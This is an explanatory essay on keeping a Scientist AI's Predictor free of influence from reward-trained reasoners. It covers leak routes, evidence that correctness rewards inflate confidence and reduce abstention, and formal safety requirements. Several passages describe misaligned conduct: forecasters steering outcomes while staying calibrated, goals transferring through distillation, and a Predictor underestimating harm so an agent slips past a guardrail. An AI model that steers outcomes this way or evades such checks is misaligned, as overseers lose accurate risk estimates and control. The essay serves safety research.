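# Keeping a Scientist AI's world model free of influence from reward-trained reasoning components

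## The world model, the reasoning component and what can leak between them

A Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities, and has no goals of its own. If asked whether a drug will work against a lung disease, or whether running a piece of code will open a security hole, it would return a probability and the argument behind it. It would do nothing to get the drug approved or the code run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, because a capable agent with a badly specified goal may deceive people or resist shutdown to reach it.

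The strongest reasoning systems available learned to reason through rewards for correct answers and completed tasks, which is close to the kind of training the Scientist AI is meant to avoid. Its developers have to decide whether to include such a reasoner and, if so, how to keep the rewards from influencing the Scientist AI's probabilities. The answer depends first on what each part of the system does.

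### From two parts to three

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly to guard against overconfident predictions. The system is meant to help human scientists, act as a "guardrail" by checking the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on how to build still more capable AI safely.

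*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates the design with definitions and theorems and divides the system into different parts. The Predictor is a trained network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of how probable y is given x. The Explainer proposes further statements that might bear on the query, such as a candidate cause or the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates how likely each of these is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of proposals. The Scaffold is explicit, auditable code that surrounds both components and calls the Predictor and any other tools. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of some specified harm past a set threshold. A preprocessing step rewrites the training data so that a sentence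 from a web page becomes "source S stated X", and only measurements, executed computations and proofs enter as plain facts.

In 2025, "world model" meant the part of the system that generates theories, but in the 2026 design the Explainer does much of that work. The part that needs protecting is now the Predictor, because its numbers count as the system's beliefs.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), LawZero's non-technical overview, calls the same two learned parts the estimator and the generator, and argues that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges them, much as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof. This division is why a powerful but untrusted reasoner looks usable. The division is weaker during training than at answer time, because in the 2026 design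 the Explainer's proposals also supply training signal to the Predictor. The Predictor learns about unobserved matters, such as whether a claim in a newspaper is true, by assigning probabilities to statements the Explainer picks, so the untrusted part has some influence over what the trusted part learns from.

### The target: a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities that follows, by Bayes' rule, from a prior and a fixed body of data. Suppose a chemist gives a compound a one-in-three chance of inhibiting some enzyme. An assay then comes back positive, which happens nine times in ten for compounds that inhibit the enzyme and three times in ten for compounds that don't. The posterior probability that this compound inhibits the enzyme is

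(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Given that prior and that result, no other number is correct. Bengio and colleagues write the general case as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. They call a Predictor honest when it approximates Pₙ and the downstream effects of an answer don't influence the answer. An honest Predictor can still be wrong about the world, because it would reproduce the errors in a posterior that came from a bad prior or thin data.

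The Scientist AI proposal requires a training objective that equals zero at the posterior and is positive everywhere else, but it leaves the formula open. A proper scoring rule is the standard tool for statements whose truth is eventually recorded.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability q once the outcome y is known (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Two rules cover most practice:

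- Log score: S(q, y) = y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q). Higher is better, and the maximum is 0.
- Brier loss: B(q, y) = (q − y)². Lower is better.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. If 60 per cent of a large batch of compounds with the same history as the one above inhibit the enzyme, reporting 0.6 for each gives an expected log score of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673 and an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 0.95 gives −1.229 and 0.3625, which are both worse. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 40 per cent of compounds that do not inhibit the enzyme, each of which lowers the total log score by about 3.

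If the true probability is p and the reported probability is q, the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, here 0.35² = 0.1225, and the second is the irreducible uncertainty, here 0.24. The log score behaves similarly but penalizes extreme errors more heavily. A forecaster that reports 0.9999 on a false statement loses about 9 points under the log score, while the Brier loss cannot exceed 1.

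A small change to training can break this property. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a classifier trained with double weight on one class. They count the extra weight as a preference, and ordinary log-likelihood training as having none. In the compound example, double weight on "inhibits" moves the best report from 0.6 to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75, so it is now optimal for the classifier to exaggerate, although nobody specified that it should.

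Scoring also needs an outcome to score against. Nobody will ever directly record what a witness privately intended, so a probability for that statement can be judged only by how much it helps explain the records that do exist. Training corrects the Predictor least directly on such queries, and outside influence on them would presumably be hardest to notice.

### Why a builder would want an outcome-trained reasoner

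In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a checker grades the result, and training makes whatever the model wrote in its successful attempts more likely. The checker may compare a mathematical answer with an answer key, run tests on a program, or check whether an agent completed its task. The steps the model writes before its answer are called the reasoning trace. In the basic form of the method, only the result is graded, so training reinforces any trace that leads to the right answer, even if its argument is faulty.

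Distillation passes on what a model has learned without repeating the trial and grading. A builder trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. These outputs can be the teacher's answers, its whole traces, or the probabilities it gives to each next word. The student is never trained on the reward directly, but it learns to imitate behaviour that the reward produced.

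None of this is proper scoring. For the compound above, if a correct yes-or-no answer is rewarded with 1, a model that answers "yes" receives 0.6 on average, whether it assigned "yes" a probability of 0.6 or 0.95. Such a reward therefore doesn't correct overconfidence.

Computing a posterior exactly would require summing over every combination of the unobserved statements that might matter. Three hundred yes-or-no statements already have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the 2026 design sets no limit on the number of statements, which can be in natural language, mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues accept that the exact posterior cannot be computed in practice. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of infinite data and computation. Short of that, they rely on safety margins and on abstaining when uncertainty is large.

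A real system can find the few statements that matter most for a query and average over those. A good proof sketch, for example, can justify much more confidence in a conjecture than a network's immediate guess. Outcome-trained reasoners have become strong at finding good proof sketches, so a builder with access to one needs a reason not to use it as the Explainer. The builder will also be tempted to use the reasoner to build the Predictor, because its weights hold a great deal of knowledge that the Predictor needs and its traces would be an easy source of training data.

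### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious harm is distorted probabilities, as when the Predictor reports 0.95 but the posterior is 0.6. Bengio and colleagues single out confident errors of this kind. For a tolerance ρ, they collect the queries where the Predictor's probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. At ρ = 0.2, this covers reports above 0.9 where the posterior is below 0.8, as in the example, and reports below 0.1 where the posterior is above 0.2. Such errors need not serve any purpose. Where outcomes exist, an evaluator can find them by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

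Dispositions or goals can transfer too, and they may barely affect average scores. For example, if a Predictor reports 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5, but only on one query in a million, its average log score drops by less than two millionths. If the Scaffold relies on those queries to block a harmful action, the system is unsafe despite its excellent average score. This is one reason the 2026 design requires training to give safety-relevant queries a guaranteed share of the weight.

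The paper also argues that such patterns are very unlikely to arise by accident. In its example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require a wrong safety verdict on 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the full pattern would have probability 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. However, the theorem starts from the probability of the dangerous patterns in the network's initial state and assumes that training does not make them much more likely. A reasoner that already pursues goals may contain this kind of coordinated behaviour, and copying its weights or imitating its outputs could then transfer the behaviour to the Predictor without relying on chance.

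The remaining damage is sensitivity to the effects of one's own answers. A forecast of a bank run can start one. A good Predictor should know this and be able to estimate what would happen if the Scaffold released a given number, but training should not favour some answers for what they bring about. A toy model in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy does not prevent this. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of an upward step equals the published forecast if that forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range comes true. A forecaster could steer the number to a target by publishing 3/4 whenever the number is below it and 1/4 whenever it is above, and still be perfectly calibrated. Consequence-invariance is meant to address this danger by requiring that training never favour a predictor for what deploying its answers would bring about.

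Reward training does not introduce all three equally. Grading mathematics against a stored answer key can distort probabilities without any feedback from the world. Grading an agent by what it achieved in a live environment trains it directly on the effects of its outputs.

### The leak routes

A leak is any route by which reward pressure on another component changes the Predictor's probabilities, dispositions or training data. The presence of an untrusted reasoner in the system is not in itself a leak. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to query an untrusted agent and have the Predictor assess the agent's proposals. They note that the whole system may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not. The risk lies in what the agent returns. The routes below are in the order a builder would face the decisions. The last column gives the kind of damage most worth looking for, which is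 a judgement and does not rule out the other kinds.

| Leak route | What reaches the Predictor | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Copied starting weights | Parameters that reward has already shaped | Dispositions; distorted probabilities |
| Distillation | A teacher's answers or probabilities as training targets | Dispositions; distorted probabilities |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | Text by an outcome-trained reasoner as training data | Distorted probabilities; dispositions |
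| Training of the Explainer | A reward-driven choice of which statements to learn from | Distorted probabilities |
| Shared parameters | Reward gradients through a common network | Dispositions; distorted probabilities |
| Answer-time loops | A reasoner's selection of samples to average over | Distorted probabilities |
| Reused deployment records | Outcomes that earlier answers helped to cause | Sensitivity to own effects |
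| Checkpoint selection | A choice among saved versions by task success or later results | Sensitivity to own effects; distorted probabilities |

Checkpoint selection belongs in the table even though it doesn't change any weights. A builder who saves fifty versions of the Predictor and keeps the one that led to the best results after release has optimised for those results, by selection rather than by gradient descent. The 2026 requirement therefore covers the rule for choosing checkpoints as well as the objective and the updates.

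## What rewarding final answers does to a model's probabilities

Take the compounds from the earlier example again: 60 per cent of them inhibit the enzyme, and the model cannot tell which. It answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, and a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

A model that answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time earns 0.52 per question on average, and a model that always answers "yes" earns 0.60. The average reward rises with p, the probability of answering "yes", all the way to p = 1, so any hedging lowers it.

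The training signal follows the same pattern. A network typically computes p from a raw score z as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training shifts z in proportion to the slope of the objective with respect to z. For the 0/1 reward the slope is 0.2p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1 but never turns negative. For the log score it is 0.6 − p, which is zero at 0.6 and negative above it. At p = 0.95, the log score has a slope of −0.35 and so lowers p, while the reward has a slope of about +0.01 and still raises it slightly.

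In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state a version of this for whole responses. They say that unless training includes a term that favours variety, the optimum puts all the probability on a single trace and answer. That is slightly too strong, because any mixture of correct responses also earns the full reward, but nothing in the reward keeps the mixture broad. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With this penalty at weight β, training multiplies the starting odds of "yes" by e^(0.2/β), so at β = 0.1 a starting probability of 0.6 rises to about 0.92.

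When the model can work out the answer, as with an equation it can solve, it should give that answer a probability near 1. The reward does harm on questions the model can't resolve, because it pushes the model towards certainty there too.

### Penalties and credit for abstaining

Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model may decline to answer. If it has to answer and a wrong answer loses k points, the slope of the expected reward in p becomes 0.2(1 + k), so the push towards certainty gets stronger.

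Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 at t = 0.9. For the compounds, answering "yes" gains 0.2 on average at t = 0.5 and loses 0.6 at t = 0.75, so the best policy switches from answering to declining. Partial credit does the same job: paying 1 for a correct answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer is the same rule on a different scale.

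Setting t = 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response to such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who merely keeps the model with the highest benchmark scores therefore applies some of the same pressure to guess.

A threshold also gives less information about a model's confidence than a stated probability does. At t = 0.75, the model only has to learn whether its confidence is above or below 0.75, so it acts the same way at 0.76 as at 0.99. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward would train the model to report the probability itself, which matters mainly for training the Explainer.

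### Calibration before any reward

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses the log score on each next word. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this produces calibrated answers as a by-product. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on some class of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Moving probability away from the answers it rates most likely on those questions would lower its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The paper proves part of this argument and conjectures the rest.

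To test it, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering, so some of the miscalibration in reasoning models would exist without any reward. Their explanation is that to be calibrated, a model has to be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, which is hard to do ahead of a long derivation.

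The best-known plots of calibration before and after reinforcement learning are in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and Kalai and colleagues reprint them. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D matched how often each was right, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. That training relied largely on human preferences, so the plots are early evidence about reward training in general rather than about training on graded final answers.

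### One model before and after correctness rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a 0/1 correctness reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a good forecaster should often have been unsure. The training algorithm was a modified GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before and after training, they asked the model for an answer and a numerical confidence.

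| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, after | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, after | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than a coin flip.

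After training, the calibration error was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets. Both figures exactly equal the share of questions the model got wrong, and the Brier losses match too, as they would if the model stated near-certainty on practically every answer. The calibration error fell on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely moved, the error rose. The base model's average stated confidence was already high, though it works out at no more than about 0.93. Training removed what little variation there was, even though the stated confidence played no part in the reward.

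Ma and colleagues saw a similar drift in Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also measured calibration error only in groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, so that rising accuracy would be less likely to hide overconfidence. This error grew from 0.312 to 0.362. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

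*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes models trained on correctness rewards as systematically overconfident, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives experimental and theoretical evidence that calibration declines under GRPO-style training. The training algorithm can itself cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), GRPO produced overconfident forecasts of random outcomes even with a log-likelihood reward, because of how it rescales rewards within each group, while two other algorithms produced calibrated forecasts.

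### Questions that have no answer

Another way to look for the pressure is to ask unanswerable questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with a crucial fact missing. They had told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. All four declined to answer much less often after training. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8 per cent of one set of unanswerable word problems, and the other three models declined 1 per cent or less.

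Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same Qwen model declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. It lost 5 points of accuracy on grade-school mathematics and 7 on a set of forty competition problems, but none on a broader 500-problem set. The smallest model's refusal rate barely recovered, reaching 4 per cent.

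The revised reward teaches the model to recognize defective questions, but gives it no reason to admit that a sound question is too hard. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that is sure a problem has an answer still does best by guessing, even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of finding that answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Both learned to reason by imitating the traces of other reasoning models, so the drop is evidence about habits inherited from those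 models and only indirectly about reward.

More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. In most categories, abstention improved as the models were trained to imitate example answers and then trained on preferences, but it fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The measurement is somewhat noisy because a small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out.

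### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

Some evidence points the other way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model picked one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129, while the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 onto the same backbone had 0.042. Their accuracy was nearly equal (0.718 and 0.727), so greater skill at the task can't explain the gap.

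The published tables give identical figures in every column for the reasoning model QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking mode on. This looks like a copying error, and it weakens the paper's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. The main pattern does not depend on that comparison.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to slow thinking, in which the model tries alternatives and backtracks before it commits. Calibration improved as the trace went on and got worse when they removed those behaviours, and ordinary models improved when examples in the prompt led them to think in the same way. So the benefit seems to come from what the model does at answer time. The improvement is also relative to a badly overconfident baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which put more than 80 per cent of its answers in the two highest confidence bands. Damani and colleagues held the starting model fixed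 and changed only the reward training, which is closer to the question a builder has to answer. The two results are compatible because a correctness reward can make stated confidence less accurate while careful thinking makes it more accurate, and a given reasoning model shows the combined effect.

### Different measurements of confidence

Part of the remaining disagreement arises because "confidence" can refer to several quantities. A researcher can read the probabilities of the words a model writes, ask it for a number, count how often repeated samples agree, or record whether it declines to answer. These measures can give different results for the same model. In Damani and colleagues' reward-trained model, the average probability of the words in an answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. The model still carried information about which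 answers were likely to be right, but its stated confidence no longer reflected that information. Both measures were about equally overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.36 and 0.37.

How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy also depends on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in different ways on the same mathematics problems and measured how sharply each concentrated its next-word probabilities. Before any reasoning, this concentration predicted the original model's success on a problem with an AUROC of 0.594. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.320, which means the model tended to be more concentrated on the problems it then failed. But when measured over finished reasoning traces, the same model's confidence was the most useful of any model tested. Voting only among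 its most confident tenth of traces raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, while similar filtering lowered accuracy for the copies trained by imitation. These tests measure only ranking, and a model can rank its answers well while overstating every probability.

Abstention is a less direct measure of belief, because it also depends on how sure a model must be before it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold at about 39 per cent for Gemma 27B when none is specified. If reward training lowered it to 10 per cent, the model would abstain less even if its probabilities stayed the same. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports similar behaviour in reasoning models that internally register a problem as unsolvable but still answer it. The abstention studies are therefore good evidence that reward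 changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it changes the model's probabilities.

### What to expect in an affected world model

None of these experiments tested a Predictor, which never has to choose an answer. The following is an extrapolation from the closest comparisons, the stated number and the word probability.

A Predictor affected by this pressure should give too many probabilities near 0 and 1 and too few in between, especially on questions that look like graded problems but lack the facts needed to settle them. Asked about the dog's dose, it might put 0.95 on a specific number of milligrams, in effect assuming a weight for the dog. Its calibration could look fine, or even improved, on the kind of material the reward covered, and get worse elsewhere. A test should therefore compare it with a version that never had contact with the reasoner, on unfamiliar questions where the two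 are about equally accurate.

Overconfidence matters for safety even if the errors serve no purpose. Suppose the Scaffold blocks any answer that raises the odds of some harm by more than 1 per cent, and the correct figure for one answer is 3 per cent. If an overconfident Predictor reports 0.1 per cent, the Scaffold lets the answer through. Overconfidence also undermines the plan to abstain when uncertainty is high, because the reported probability no longer reflects that uncertainty.

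Overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model has goals. The derivation at the start of this section assumes only an objective that is linear in p, and Qwen2.5-7B was already overconfident before anyone rewarded it. A well-calibrated model can still have goals, as the toy forecaster described earlier shows. The studies here measured confidence and abstention, mostly in open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and did not test whether the models had acquired goals. A builder who finds inflated probabilities has good reason to check whether reward-trained components have influenced the world model, but will need other tests to learn whether they also passed on dispositions.

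## Writing the rule for what may train the world model

The 2026 design has separate requirements to guard against overconfidence and hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues specify where the training objective must have its minimum, which information must never reach training, and how the rest of the system may choose between answers once the Predictor is finished. Together, these requirements give a builder a rule for which training signals may influence the Predictor.

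### An objective with one minimum

Requirement 3.34 concerns the objective J, the quantity that training tries to reduce. J assigns a number to a whole Predictor Q, with

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ.

A Predictor that differs from the posterior on even one query in its range therefore has a positive J. For the compound with a posterior of 0.6, a suitable term would be (q − 0.6)², the misreporting penalty in the Brier loss.

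A builder can't compute that term directly, because it contains the posterior that the Predictor is supposed to find. The builder can score the Predictor on records, but a network can get a perfect log score on a fixed set of true statements by giving each of them probability 1, whatever it answers about everything else. A full objective must therefore also tie the Predictor's answers about unrecorded statements to the prior and to one another. Bengio and colleagues intend training to work by removing inconsistencies between these answers and the prior, and among the answers themselves.

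### No signal from consequences

Requirement 3.36 bars any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor based on the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. It applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoints. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains why cutting off live feedback isn't enough. A system that modelled its own effects might learn to bias its forecasts so that engineers gave it more computing power, because that would reduce its future errors.

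Training may still penalize the Predictor for disagreeing with the posterior about what releasing a number would cause, but it must not penalize the Predictor because the outcome was bad.

Even a proper scoring rule can introduce the forbidden training signal by rewarding forecasts for their effect on the world. In the toy model described earlier, publishing a forecast q between 1/4 and 3/4 makes the event happen with probability q. The forecast's average Brier loss is therefore q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but 0.1875 at q = 0.25 or 0.75. A developer who released several versions and kept the one with the smallest error would favour forecasters that make the world more predictable.

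Gradient descent on the same outcomes would not create this pressure if it treated each outcome y as fixed. The slope of the loss would then be 2(q − y), which averages zero because y averages q. A rule that covered only the update step would not address the pressure that comes from choosing between versions.

### Shuffling the future

Requirement 5.4 states the same idea mathematically. An earlier essay, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, proposed a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. This leaves only one valid prediction. Without this restriction, an oracle may have several correct answers when forecasts can fulfil themselves, and asking it to pick the one that is best for humanity brings back the problem of specifying good goals.

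Bengio and colleagues define this kind of indifference using shuffles. A shuffle σ is a one-to-one rearrangement of all possible worlds that doesn't change the past or the prior probability of any event. The past here means the dataset and anything that could have caused it. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin next week, a shuffle could swap heads and tails in every world, along with whatever follows from each.

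Write σQ for the Predictor that answers each query the way Q answers the shuffled query. Then:

- a Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and query;
- an objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ);
- a training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

Requirement 5.4 says that the objective and the training process must be invariant under these shuffles. The exact posterior is invariant too, because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the dataset, and the shuffles change neither. A useless Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant. Partly trained networks almost never are, because their errors are asymmetric, so the paper doesn't require every Predictor produced during training to be invariant.

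Suppose an objective favoured Predictors whose answers made heads more likely. After the swap, the favoured Predictors would make tails more likely, so J(Q) and J(σQ) would differ and the objective would fail. Bengio and colleagues use this argument to show that rewarding preferred futures breaks Requirement 5.4 as well as 3.36, but they leave open exactly how the two requirements are related.

Their random walk shows which behaviour invariance excludes. Call the moving number z, and take the shuffle that mirrors up and down: it flips the noise behind every step and replaces every published forecast q with 1 − q. An invariant forecaster must satisfy

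Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

A forecaster that steers towards 5 publishes 3/4 at both z = 2 and z = −2, because both are below its target. The equation requires 1/4 at z = −2, so this forecaster is not invariant. A forecaster that steers towards 0 publishes 1/4 at z = 2 and 3/4 at z = −2, which satisfies the equation. Invariance therefore does not protect against steering towards a target that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

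In a second version, the walk runs around a ring from a random starting point. Shuffles can then map any position to any other, so an invariant forecaster can't steer towards any of them. The protection in a real system depends on how many such symmetries exist and fit into the Predictor's query language. The paper does not analyse this.

The requirement leaves another gap because it applies to training, not to the resulting Predictor. An invariant training process with a symmetric starting point could still produce a Predictor that steers towards 5, provided it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards −5. The safety argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that training won't, by chance, produce a Predictor that steers towards a dangerous target.

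### Choices made by the Scaffold

Something still has to choose when several forecasts are self-consistent. Suppose that publishing a 5 per cent chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm enough for 5 per cent to be right, while publishing 90 per cent frightens them enough for 90 per cent to be right. Both numbers satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" means that the Scaffold sets the number from outside, so that releasing it can change the future but provides no evidence about the past.

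Under Requirement 5.19, the Scaffold must use explicit, audited criteria to make this choice, to decide when to withhold an answer, and to choose among internally coherent candidates. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the fixed dataset, results on a static test suite and the Predictor's own estimate of harm. The Scaffold may publish 5 per cent because a bank run is bad, as long as people can read the rule it followed. An outcome-trained reasoner that was free to pick the answer would fail the requirement, because nobody can read its criterion from its weights.

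### The safety theorem

Theorem 5.26 addresses the danger of hitting a bad target by chance. The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after the Scaffold has filtered them, raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues measure this increase under the posterior Pₙ, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

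For every training step, the theorem states that

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined over narrow bands of Predictors with similar values of J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization. Training may then raise the fraction within a band, and C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which it rises, across all bands and steps.

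The proof takes a few lines. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over bands, of

P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

The second term is at most C_bad times the band's initial dangerous fraction, by the definition of C_bad. That fraction is at most R_shell, and the band probabilities add up to 1, which gives the bound. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million, whichever bands training passed through. If C_bad were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

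The strength of the argument therefore depends on the size of the two factors, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither is directly computable in practice. In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio spoke of conditions sufficient to guarantee a "vanishingly small probability" of the AI doing harm of its own accord. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, was more guarded when announcing the paper, describing the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

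The paper argues that R_shell should be small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors, as in the chatbot example. It adds that these errors may not be rare if they lie in directions where J barely changes, because many Predictors in the same band could then share them.

The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in training points towards the dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something the optimizer responds to, such as gradient size or loss curvature. Bengio and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the logarithm of this accidental boost grows with the number of errors the harm requires, which is far smaller than the number of queries the Predictor can answer.

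### What outcome training does to the argument

The reason for expecting a small C_bad was that nothing in training rewarded underestimates of harm, but outcome training can reward them directly. Suppose a builder trains the Predictor on how many tasks an agent completes while the Scaffold checks its actions. The Scaffold blocks any action that the Predictor rates as too harmful, so each underestimate of harm lets another action through and may allow the agent to finish another task.

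In the chatbot example, suppose reward raised the chance of each of the 10,000 wrong verdicts from 1 in 100 to 999,999 in a million. The rough probability of the full pattern would rise from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 0.99. C_bad would then have to be about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which would completely offset the pattern's original rarity.

Different rewards break different parts of the specification. The following distinction is an inference from the definitions of Bengio and colleagues, who don't sort individual rewards this way.

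A 0/1 reward for matching a fixed answer key in mathematics breaks Requirement 3.34, because when the model is unsure, the reward is highest at certainty instead of at the posterior. It doesn't clearly break Requirement 3.36, because the answer key is part of the fixed dataset and nothing the model writes can change it. The reward also passes the formal test for an objective, because shuffles don't change the past, so Q and σQ give the same answers to these problems and earn the same reward.

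Rewarding the model for succeeding in an environment it acts on breaks both requirements. The reward is highest for whatever output gets the task done, which may not be the posterior, and the reward depends on what the output caused. A simulated environment doesn't avoid the problem, because Requirement 3.36 also covers predicted consequences.

Each requirement supports a different part of the safety case. Besides the theorem, the paper argues more simply that, in the limit of training, as Q approaches Pₙ, the system becomes as safe as it would be with the exact posterior. This argument needs no assumption about C_bad, but it assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. Training on an answer key undermines this argument because the Predictor no longer approaches Pₙ. Training on task success does the same and also removes the reason to expect a small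 C_bad.

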